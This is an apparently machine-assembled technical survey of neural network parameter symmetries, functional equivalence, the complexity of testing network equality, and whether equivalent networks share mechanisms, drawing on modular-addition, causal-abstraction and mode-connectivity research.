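### Deep polynomial networks

Neurons that raise a weighted sum z to a power m don't have this problem with signs. Since (−z)ᵐ is either zᵐ or −zᵐ, reversing the sign of z is just a rescaling by −1.

Low powers still satisfy identities that mix neurons, such as the rotations of squaring neurons. Higher powers satisfy fewer, because the mth powers of up to m + 1 weighted sums are linearly independent if no two of the sums are parallel. Two networks with one hidden layer of h neurons have at most 2h different weighted sums between them. So if m is at least 2h − 1 and neither network has idle or parallel neurons, the two networks can compute the same function only if their neurons match up to order and scale.

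Shahverdi and colleagues list deep networks for which known symmetries have been proven to connect all weight settings with the same function, leaving aside idle and redundant neurons. The symmetries are reordering and nonzero rescaling for activations that raise their input to a power, if the power is large enough relative to the layer widths; reordering and sign flips for tanh; and changes of basis for linear networks whose hidden layers are equally wide. The completeness theorem for attention covers only a single layer, and the corresponding question for deep attention networks with softmax is open.

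Gegenfurtner and colleagues note that Usevich and colleagues establish the identifiability of deep polynomial networks by examining pairs of adjacent layers. This method fails for ReLU networks because earlier layers can confine a neuron to one of ReLU's linear pieces. A power function with m ≥ 2 is curved on every interval, so limiting its inputs can't make it linear. Each pair must still be identifiable, and a pair in which squaring neurons feed a single output is not.

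### The difficulty of testing equality

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can test whether two ReLU networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. For any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one, the problem is coNP-complete. This means that a short proof always exists when the functions differ, but a fast test for equality would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

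The proof turns a logical formula into a network with two hidden layers. Take the formula "not x₁, and (x₁ or x₂)", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The corresponding network is

ReLU(T(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂))

Each inner ReLU gives a penalty of 1 when the assignment violates one part of the formula. T is zero at the four corners, where each input is 0 or 1, and negative everywhere else, which prevents fractional inputs from passing as solutions. The network outputs 0.4 at (0, 1), which satisfies the formula, and 0 at the other three corners. If no assignment satisfies a formula, its network outputs 0 on every input. Testing whether a network built this way equals the zero network is therefore as hard as deciding whether a formula has a solution.

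The problem remains just as hard when the target function is fixed in advance. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows this for every family of target functions that networks with two or more hidden layers can compute, as long as we can construct those networks efficiently. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two networks are equal within a tolerance is coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) explains how to repair a gap in that proof. The short proof that two networks differ should specify which neurons are on, and a linear program can then find an input where they differ by more than the tolerance.

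The polynomial-time test for bottleneck networks assumes generic weights. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that testing equality is coNP-hard for arbitrary weights, with or without a bottleneck. They expect the problem to remain intractable for wider networks with generic weights, but have not proved it.

Suppose a list of invariants could be computed quickly from a ReLU network's weights, and two networks had the same list if and only if they computed the same function. Comparing lists would then be a fast test of functional equality. These results imply that, for networks with two or more hidden layers, such a list can exist only if P = NP.

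### Equal outputs on a dataset

Far more weight settings give the same outputs on a finite dataset than on all inputs. Lanzillotta and Hofmann's flat oceans are regions of weight settings that give exactly or nearly the same outputs on a dataset. These regions are convex, meaning the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. Rescaling orbits generally aren't convex because they are curved.

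Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights (−1, −1, 3) and a dataset has three examples with features (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The neuron's weighted sums are 2, 2 and −2, so it outputs 0 on the last example. If we add t · (1, 1, −1) to the weights, the sums become 2, 2 and 2t − 2. The neuron's outputs on the dataset stay the same until t exceeds 1, when its output on the last example becomes positive. But on a new example with features (0, 0, 1), its output drops from 3 to 3 − t as soon as t is positive.

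Lanzillotta and Hofmann find such directions in whole networks as follows:

1. They run the trained network on the dataset and fix the slope of every activation function, separately for each example.
2. In this simplified network, changing one layer's weights by a matrix A changes the output on example i by DᵢAhᵢ. Here hᵢ contains the features that enter the layer, and Dᵢ carries a change in the layer's weighted sums to the output. Setting DᵢAhᵢ to zero for every example gives linear equations for A.
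3. They combine the solutions for different layers, checking that changes in one layer don't invalidate the solutions for another.
4. They measure how far the weights can move in the real network before switching neurons alter the outputs.

The free directions have three sources. Suppose a layer has n neurons and p incoming parameters per neuron. Let r be the number of dimensions that the features span, s the number that the rows of the matrices Dᵢ span, and k the number of independent equations. The number of free dimensions is then

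n(p − r) + r(n − s) + (rs − k)

The first term counts directions that the features never use, and the middle term counts changes that have no effect through the later layers. The last term arises because a feature and a route to the output may each occur in the data but never on the same input. In the one-neuron example, n = 1, p = 3, r = 3, s = 1 and k = 2. The features use every direction, so the single free dimension comes entirely from the last term.

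The digit-recognising networks from the first section show the same pattern. In their second and third hidden layers, 16–64% of the parameter dimensions were free, but directions that the features never use made up only 0–7% of all parameter dimensions. The last term accounted for 76–91% of the freedom in the second layer and 32–64% in the third, almost entirely because some neurons were off on some of the examples.

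These percentages describe the network with fixed slopes, so they don't measure how far the weights can move. In the real networks, at least 90% of free directions (at 95% confidence) kept the outputs within 0.001 at every tested distance up to 0.316. This was at least 100 times as far as in arbitrary directions.

Widening the layers from 32 to 256 neurons raised the free share of the second layer at the end of training from 6.7% to 87.9%. Increasing the depth from two to five hidden layers of 128 neurons lowered it from 79.9% to zero. Grigsby and colleagues found that depth makes hidden symmetries more common, but they counted freedom across whole untrained networks and over random inputs, so the two results don't conflict.

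Rescaling adds little to this freedom. In three networks with 64 neurons per layer, the flat oceans covered about 94.5% of the dimensions in which the weights could begin to move without changing the outputs on the data. Rescaling covered roughly another 5%, leaving 0.2–1.2% unexplained.

Most of the free directions also had no effect on new inputs. When Lanzillotta and Hofmann added 10,000 new images of the same kind to the original 10,000, 94–99% of the free dimensions in the hidden layers remained. Almost all remained when the new inputs were pure noise. Some of the free directions may therefore come from hidden symmetries that preserve the function on every input, although testing a finite number of inputs can't establish that.

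### When two invariant values differ

Suppose an invariant under reordering and rescaling differs between two ReLU networks by more than rounding error can explain. The table shows what this difference implies at each level of equality.

| Question | What the difference shows | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Are the weights in the same orbit? | They are not | Nothing more is needed |
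| Do the networks compute the same function? | They do not, if at least one of them is identifiable; otherwise they may | One input with different outputs, or a proof of equality |
| Do they give the same outputs on the dataset? | Nothing | Running both networks on it |

For the middle row, only one of the two networks has to be identifiable, because its fibre is then a single orbit and the other network lies outside it. Ramakrishnan's three conditions can establish identifiability for networks with one hidden layer. For generic bottleneck networks with two hidden layers, checking the signs in the second layer is enough. Most deeper networks have no such check. Testing random inputs may reveal a difference between the two functions, but finding none doesn't prove that they are equal.

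For the last row, path products and normalised weights are often too sensitive. In the example with three features, both change with t even though no output on the dataset changes. A researcher who cares only about behaviour on the data could compare each neuron's outputs on the examples, which are 2, 2 and 0 for every t up to 1. That comparison leaves out the neuron's outputs on other inputs, including the drop from 3 to 3 − t on the new example.

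## Whether equal weights up to symmetry, or equal functions, mean equal mechanisms

To draw conclusions about mechanisms from invariants, a researcher needs at least one of three further claims:

1. Two networks in the same orbit have the same mechanism.
2. Two networks that compute the same function have the same mechanism.
3. Two networks in different orbits have different mechanisms.

Claims 2 and 3 both have counterexamples, and whether claim 1 is true depends on which symmetries we allow. Claims 2 and 3 are also incompatible, because hidden symmetries produce networks that compute the same function but lie in different orbits. If claims 1 and 3 were true, a separating set of invariants would settle every comparison, while claim 2 would mean that nobody needed to look at the weights.

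### Networks in the same orbit

Claim 1 rests on two premises. The first is that a symmetry only moves a network's intermediate results to other neurons, or expresses them in other units or along other axes. The second is that an explanation of how the network works doesn't depend on which neurons, units or axes the network uses.

An obvious objection is that the same change can affect two points of one orbit differently. Take the ReLU neuron with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2, and its rescaled version with (0.6, 0.8) and 10. Deleting every weight smaller than 1 leaves the original neuron unchanged, but removes both incoming weights from the rescaled one, which then outputs zero. Adding 0.1 to each incoming weight raises the output on the input (1, 1) from 14 to 14.4 in the original and to 16 in the rescaled version. Further training can also make the two neurons compute different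 functions.

The reply is that these are facts about procedures applied to the weights, not about the computation. If we adjust the procedure to match the rescaled weights, it affects both neurons the same way. For example, a threshold of 1 for the original incoming weights becomes 0.2 for the rescaled ones. A pruning rule based on the path products needs no adjustment, because the products are 6 and 8 in both versions.

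This reply works if "mechanism" means the way a network computes its outputs. It is less helpful for predicting whether a planned round of fine-tuning will remove a behaviour, because the procedure is then fixed in advance. Claim 1 still applies there if we allow only reorderings of neurons as symmetries. Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons respond in the same way to magnitude pruning, to independent noise of equal strength on every weight, and to standard optimisers.

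Some differences in how networks react arise between orbits rather than from the choice of weights within one. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained ReLU networks to add numbers modulo 31. In some runs they changed the learning rule so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received a gradient of the same size. The effective number of neurons in use, calculated from the lengths of their outgoing weight vectors, rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256. Rescaling could change that number without changing the function. But a version of the measure that also accounts for each neuron's average activity is unaffected by rescaling, and it rose from 34% to 81% of the layer, so the two kinds of network lie in different orbits.

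When Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random, the networks that spread the computation over more neurons also kept more of their accuracy. Deleting a whole neuron removes the same contribution at every point of an orbit, so this difference doesn't depend on which point of its orbit each network occupies, and it isn't evidence against claim 1.

Symmetries that mix neurons pose a more serious problem for claim 1. In a bilinear layer with one output, the neurons x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ lie in the same orbit as (x₁ + x₃)x₂ and x₃(x₄ − x₂) under the full group O(h, h). Deleting the second neuron leaves x₁x₂ in one version and (x₁ + x₃)x₂ in the other. No change of order, units or axes turns one into the other, so the first premise fails for individual neurons, though it still holds for the layer's output as a whole. For this group, claim 1 is therefore true of explanations that treat the layer as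 one unit but false of those that assign a role to each neuron.

### Two ways to compute x₁²x₂²

Claim 2 fails for networks with just two bilinear layers. The function x₁²x₂² can be written as (x₁x₂)² or as (x₁²)(x₂²), and each form corresponds to a network:

- The product-first network computes y = x₁x₂ in its first layer and y · y in its second.
- The squares-first network computes y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂² in its first layer and y₁y₂ in its second.

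| Input | Product-first, after layer 1 | Squares-first, after layer 1 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | (1, 4) | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | (4, 1) | 4 |
| (−1, 2) | −2 | (1, 4) | 4 |

Adding a neuron with zero weights to the first layer of the product-first network gives both networks the same shape, but there is still no layerwise symmetry that connects them. A change of basis between the layers replaces the intermediate results with linear combinations of themselves, so it preserves their span. In the product-first network, this span consists of the multiples of x₁x₂. In the squares-first network, it consists of the functions αx₁² + βx₂². The two spans share only the zero function. Symmetries within a layer can't connect the networks either, because they leave the layer's output unchanged.

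By contrast, the earlier network with intermediate results (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2 produces the same set as the squares-first network and does the same computation along different axes.

The two networks also keep different information. The product-first network's intermediate result shows whether the inputs have the same sign, but not which one is larger. The squares-first network's results show which input is larger in absolute value, but not the sign of either. A researcher who probed the first layer, by training a small classifier on its results, would reach opposite conclusions about what the two networks represent.

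Equal functions do restrict how much the final stage of a network can vary. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that each compute their scores by multiplying a d-dimensional final hidden vector by a matrix. If both matrices have rank d, the hidden vectors span all d dimensions, and the scores are equal on every input, then an invertible matrix maps one model's final hidden vectors to the other's. The rank argument for the queries and keys of an attention head also proves this.

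A language model usually has many more possible next tokens than hidden dimensions, so its final hidden vectors can meet these conditions. If two such models have equal scores, their final hidden vectors contain the same information in different coordinates. The theorem doesn't cover how the earlier layers produced those vectors, which is where the product-first and squares-first networks differ.

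### Whether the place of a computation matters

One can object that the difference between these networks is too small to count. Both multiply the same four factors, x₁, x₁, x₂ and x₂, but group them differently. If we describe the mechanism as "multiply the four factors", it is the same in both, and the layer in which each multiplication happens is a detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats low-level differences similarly. Its analogy is breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue.

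Only some interventions can show whether the two networks differ internally. Setting all the first layer's results to zero makes the output zero in both networks, and doubling them all multiplies the output by four in both, so neither intervention tells the networks apart. Hu and colleagues describe this problem as the gap between causal relevance and causal role. An intervention can show that a component affects the output without showing what the component computes, so they advise researchers to choose interventions for which rival explanations predict different results.

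Swapping intermediate results between inputs is such an intervention. We run the squares-first network on (1, 2) but replace x₁² with its value from the input (3, 1), which is 9. The output becomes 9 · 4 = 36, the correct answer for (3, 2). The product-first network has no intermediate result that depends on x₁ alone, so we can only replace its product, 2, with 3, which gives 9, the answer for (3, 1).

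The swap puts the squares-first network in a state it also reaches normally, since its first layer computes (9, 4) for the input (3, 2). The two networks therefore differ in their normal operation. The difference never shows in their outputs, but it matters to anyone who monitors or edits their internal results, because a monitor for matching signs would work on one network and fail on the other.

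The same question arises when researchers replace part of a network with a simplified version, such as a transcoder, which uses sparse features to imitate one layer of a larger model. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each entry. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that input alone, although the original layer treats it like any other. Olah worries that such a replacement could behave differently from the original on new inputs. The two networks for x₁²x₂² don't have this problem because they agree on every input.

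Olah suggests comparing intermediate states as a partial safeguard. Two sorting programs whose memory agrees after every step are probably the same program. This test separates our two networks after the first layer.

Olah also proposes comparing Jacobians and calls them a natural canonical form of a layer's weights. A Jacobian is the matrix of slopes that describes how a layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. In the toy model, penalising differences between the Jacobians removed almost all of the memorised feature. But two layers that compute the same function have the same Jacobian at every input, even if their weights lie in different orbits. Anyone who compares Jacobians layer by layer thus accepts claim 2 for single layers but rejects it for whole networks.

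Replacements that span several layers can obscure where a computation happens. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that cross-layer transcoders can turn a circuit with several successive steps into a sum of one-step circuits that matches its behaviour. The paper counts this as an error, which makes sense only if the order of steps is part of the mechanism.

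### The same method with different frequencies

Claim 3 fails for networks that learn modular addition. To add modulo 59, a network can place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/59. The whole number k is the frequency, and it determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

which is largest when c is the correct sum. This works for any k from 1 to 58, and k and 59 − k give the same scores.

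Networks with k = 1 and k = 17 give the same answers but different scores. The correct answer scores 1 in both, while an answer that is off by one scores 0.994 with k = 1 and −0.24 with k = 17. The networks therefore compute different functions and lie in different orbits, so any separating set of invariants distinguishes them. Yet a researcher would explain both the same way, changing only the value of k.

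Renumbering relates the two networks. If we multiply every number by 20 modulo 59, a circle with frequency 3 becomes one with frequency 1, because 3 · 20 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59. Sums remain correct, since 20a + 20b = 20(a + b). But renumbering isn't a parameter symmetry, because it permutes the network's inputs and its outputs, and would change the function of a network trained on almost any other task.

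Trained networks usually combine several frequencies, so a single renumbering may not be enough to match one network to another. One network that Zhong and colleagues analysed used the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Multiplying by 20 turns them into 1, 14 and 5 (counting k and 59 − k as the same), but no multiplication turns them into 1, 2 and 3. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* instead renumbers separately for each neuron, so that every neuron has frequency 1. This makes neurons from different networks easy to compare, but it doesn't correspond to any single renumbering of the task, so it can be justified only by the level at which we choose to describe the mechanism.

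This problem doesn't arise if a network uses every frequency, because renumbering then only rearranges the frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes such a network for addition modulo 23. Each of its 512 neurons specialised in one frequency, and together they covered all 11.

Networks that use the same method can differ in important ways besides their frequencies. Sager and colleagues found the same Fourier method, based on circles and angles, in their networks with 154 and with 254 effective neurons. A formula based on this method classified every held-out pair correctly, although in similar runs it accounted for only about half of the variation in the scores. When they retrained the networks on subtraction, the ones that had used fewer neurons learned about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been idle. Describing the algorithm the networks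 share therefore isn't enough to predict how quickly each will learn something new.

### Clock and pizza networks

The best-known dispute over sameness in modular addition concerns the angle-adding and slice-finding procedures of Zhong and colleagues, who call them the clock and the pizza. The score formulas of the two procedures differ by one factor:

- Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)
- Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

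The extra factor makes the pizza network's confidence depend on the distance between a and b. When they lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. For k = 1 and a − b = 29, the factor is 0.027. On a second circle with k = 2, the factor for the same pair is 0.999, so a pizza network benefits from having several circles.

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one with constant attention. Their main measure, distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the score of the correct answer depends only on a − b, and larger if it also varies among pairs with the same difference. It was 0.85 for the ordinary network and 0.17 for the constant-attention network. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores on each isolated circle, and the clock formula about 75%.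 They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each input. The clock's multiplication generally makes these responses unequal. The cosine similarity between the responses was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of network are nearly the same. They group the neurons in the first layer after attention by frequency and examine the weighted sums that enter their ReLUs. Each sum is approximately

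cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers, and the phases φ and ψ vary from neuron to neuron. If φ = ψ in every neuron, expanding the cosines gives

cos φ (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

All neurons in the group then depend on the same two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle. These sums fill a disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons depend on four numbers, and the possible values form a torus, the surface of a ring.

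Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in both. They found the same disc across hundreds of newly trained networks, whether or not attention was constant. Only networks that received the two inputs side by side formed a torus.

The two groups measured different stages, so their results don't contradict each other. Networks can share a first stage and still produce different scores. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues), a related abstract, says that both architectures contain pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions later. If so, whether a network is a clock or a pizza depends partly on which layer a researcher examines.

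Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues extend their claim to the torus, because a linear projection turns a torus into a disc. This relation is looser than any symmetry in the earlier sections, because projections discard information and can't be undone. A further projection would turn every shape into a single point. A shared projection therefore shows that two representations are related, but not that they are equivalent.

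Researchers still distinguish between clock and pizza mechanisms. Memana's *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes them as qualitatively different. Sager and colleagues measured a distance irrelevance of about 0.98 in all their networks and classified them as clocks. But their networks received the two inputs side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the torus in such networks makes the scores almost independent of a − b. A high distance irrelevance could therefore indicate either a torus or a clock.

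### Many explanations of one network

All three claims assume that each network has one mechanism to compare. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" and "A without B, or B without A".

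They searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate that fits its activity, and found 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They started from two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed and looked for neurons that could play the part of each formula's intermediate steps. A placement counted only if swapping values between inputs always had the effect that the formula predicts. They found 159 such placements, not counting those that merely narrow down another one, and both formulas fitted the network.

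Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

In these totals, the same formula in two different groups of neurons counts as two incompatible explanations. Someone who thinks the location of a computation doesn't matter would merge many of these explanations, but still wouldn't get a unique one, because two different formulas fitted the XOR network perfectly.

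The result is consistent with claim 1, but it changes what the claim can mean. Reordering a network's neurons maps its 85 circuits, with all their interpretations, onto the 85 circuits of the reordered network. Networks that differ only in the order of their neurons therefore have the same set of valid explanations. Two researchers can still choose different explanations of the same network and wrongly conclude that they have seen two mechanisms.

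Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities and make the same predictions. This position is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but harder to maintain for someone who wants to count its mechanisms. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left several candidates.

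### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

The algorithm-first method is a form of causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements an algorithm. The algorithm consists of variables that depend on one another, and an alignment assigns a part of the network's activity to each variable. The network implements the algorithm if changing a part of its activity always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two effects agree when the new values are taken from another input. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) stresses that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a particular alignment.

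Because a variable may be spread over many neurons, researchers first apply an invertible map to each layer's activity and then assign the resulting coordinates to variables. The choice of maps plays the same role as the choice of a symmetry group. The identity map respects individual neurons, and rotations treat all sets of perpendicular axes alike. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if any invertible map is allowed. They prove that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

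- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- For every layer and every output, some activity in the layer leads to that output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this is possible because the map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces its own pattern of activity, which the map can label with the values the algorithm's variables have on that input. A swap between inputs creates a new combination of labels, and the map can send this combination to any unused pattern from which the network gives the algorithm's predicted answer. The third assumption ensures that suitable patterns exist. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than distinct patterns.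 Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data.

The group of all invertible maps is so large that it leaves almost no invariants. These maps preserve only which inputs produce the same activity pattern in a layer, so these invariants can't distinguish two layers if each gives every input a different pattern.

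The squares-first network is a small example of the effect. Suppose the inputs are positive and we test whether the network implements "multiply, then square" by assigning one of the first layer's two dimensions to the variable x₁x₂. No linear direction passes the test, because the output y₁y₂ always depends on the other dimension too. But an invertible nonlinear map can replace y₁ and y₂ with the coordinates √(y₁y₂), which equals x₁x₂, and y₁/y₂. For the input (1, 2), these are 2 and 1/4. If we replace the 2 with 3, the value for the input (3, 1), and convert back, y₁ and y₂ become 1.5 and 6. The network then outputs 9, which is the result of multiplying 3 by 1 and then squaring. The network passes the test even though it never multiplies x₁ by x₂ before squaring.

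No map works in the reverse direction, because the product-first network computes the same product, 2, for the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), even though x₁² and x₂² differ between them. This violates the theorem's second assumption.

Sutter and colleagues also tested flexible maps on language models with between 31 and 410 million weights. The task was to work out which of two people received something, and the algorithm's single intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. With nonlinear maps, the interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random, untrained weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only for the fully trained model.

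In a smaller network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps fitted two of the algorithms much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. That would normally suggest where the network does its comparisons. With nonlinear maps, the difference disappeared. A third algorithm stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps, because the network seemed to contain the information the algorithm needs.

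Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear test can miss the mechanism. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

### When two algorithms are the same

Computer scientists have a similar problem deciding when two programs implement the same algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* proposes to define an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same. These classes could be as narrow as a single program or as broad as all programs that compute the same function, which would make quicksort and mergesort identical because both sort lists. The paper lists changes to a program that should preserve the algorithm but concedes that the decision is subjective. For neural networks, the narrowest option treats every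 weight setting as a separate mechanism, and the broadest treats all networks that compute the same function as one mechanism. Grouping weight settings into orbits, so that settings related by a symmetry count as one mechanism, falls between the two.

*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no suitable equivalence relation on programs exists. An equivalence relation must be transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Being in the same orbit and computing the same function are both transitive, but it is less clear whether judgements of sameness between mechanisms are.

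The two networks for x₁²x₂² show how transitivity can cause trouble. Let a first layer compute all three products, x₁x₂, x₁² and x₂², and let the second layer output

t(x₁x₂)² + (1 − t)(x₁²)(x₂²)

The output is x₁²x₂² for every t. The network uses only the squares at t = 0, only the product at t = 1, and both in between. Changing t by 0.01 hardly affects how the network works, so it seems wrong to say that such a step changes the mechanism. But if no step changes it, a hundred steps don't either, and the squares-first and product-first computations would be the same mechanism. To avoid this, we have to set a boundary somewhere, and the least arbitrary place is at the two ends, where the network stops using one of the routes. But then a network that gets 99.9% of its output from the squares has a different mechanism from one that gets all of it from them. A similarity score that changes gradually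 with t doesn't need such a boundary.

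## Measuring how similar two networks are

A similarity score measures how alike two networks are on a numerical scale, rather than only whether they are the same. Its meaning depends on which differences it ignores.

The table gives five scores for two pairs of bilinear layers. Both layers in the first pair compute x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but as described earlier, one uses the neurons x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ and the other uses (x₁ + x₃)x₂ and x₃(x₄ − x₂). Both layers in the second pair have the neurons x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, but one outputs their sum and the other their difference.

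| What we compare | What the score ignores | Same function, different neurons | Same neurons, different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | Overall scale | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Weights after the best reordering | Overall scale, order of neurons | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Activity of the neurons | Any invertible linear map | 0.50 | 1 |
| Outputs | Overall scale, everything inside the layer | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction tensors | Overall scale, everything inside the layer | 1 | 0 |

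The scores for weights are cosine similarities. In the first pair, the two weight vectors have norms √6 and √8 and a dot product of 6, so the score is 6/√48 = 0.87.

We compare activity and outputs on inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. To score activity, we predict one layer's neurons from the other's with the best linear fit and take the share of variance explained. The score is 0.50 for the first pair because (x₁ + x₃)x₂ equals x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, and x₂x₃ is uncorrelated with both neurons of the other layer. Using this score to judge whether the functions are equal would rank the two pairs in the wrong order.

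### Matching neurons and heads

Weight matching searches for the version of one network that lies closest to another. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa developed for simpler networks. For hidden neurons, the method searches for the order that maximises the dot product between the two networks' weights. Finding the best combination of orders for all layers is NP-hard, so the algorithm improves the order one layer at a time and can stop at a combination that isn't the best.

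For attention heads, the method compares the query-key and value-output products, which don't depend on each head's basis. It measures the difference between two heads as the sum of the squared differences between their products, and a standard assignment algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total difference. Tran and colleagues add a second step, which changes the basis inside each head to bring the individual weight matrices closer together. With rotary encoding, the query-key part of this step splits into a small problem for each frequency.

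For the rotation of the residual stream, a singular value decomposition gives the best choice directly if we ignore the other symmetries.

The distance that remains after matching is an upper bound on the distance between the two orbits. A small value therefore shows that the orbits are close, but a large one may only mean that the search missed a better match.

### Straight lines between trained networks

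Researchers often test a match by evaluating networks with the mixed weights (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B for several values of λ between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is the highest loss along this line minus the average loss at its two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected.

Networks that compute the same function can have a large barrier between them. One example is the two-neuron ReLU network from the first section and its swapped version. Halfway between their weights, both neurons have incoming weights (2, 0.5) and outgoing weight 4.5. On the input (1, −1), the original networks both output 20, but the midpoint network outputs 13.5.

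Barriers between unaligned networks are therefore weak evidence of any real difference. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 1,225 pairs of transformers, all with about 99% accuracy on the same number-theory task. Without alignment, the lowest accuracy along the line between each pair ranged from 11% to 82%, yet the paper describes the models as functionally equivalent.

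Low barriers usually require either alignment or a shared early phase of training, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026). In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note that the first demonstrations of low barriers with reordered neurons needed layer normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. They still find large barriers after reordering at the usual width and at twice that width.

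Their main result suggests that alignment finds shared structure in wide networks. Moving an image classifier a tenth of the way towards an aligned partner raised its accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving it towards an unaligned partner lowered its accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving it in a random direction made almost no difference.

For transformers, the lowest barriers come from learned matching. This method trains rotations and other changes of basis to lower the loss of the mixed networks, without changing the function that either original network computes. Theus and colleagues transform one network to align it with the other, while Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transform both. The table shows loss barriers from the two papers.

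| Networks | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifiers (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 language models (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| ViT-Large image classifiers (Li and Shen) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia language models, 160 million weights (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia language models, 1 billion weights (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

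In the larger models, weight matching alone hardly helped. Both papers found that learned matching kept essentially the same order of heads and neurons as weight matching, so its improvement came from the continuous changes of basis. When Li and Shen left out the value-output changes, the barrier for the 160-million-weight models doubled to 0.37.

A barrier of 0.18, which Li and Shen call "near-zero", corresponds to a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 20% higher than at the ends of the path. Model size alone doesn't determine the barrier, which stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size.

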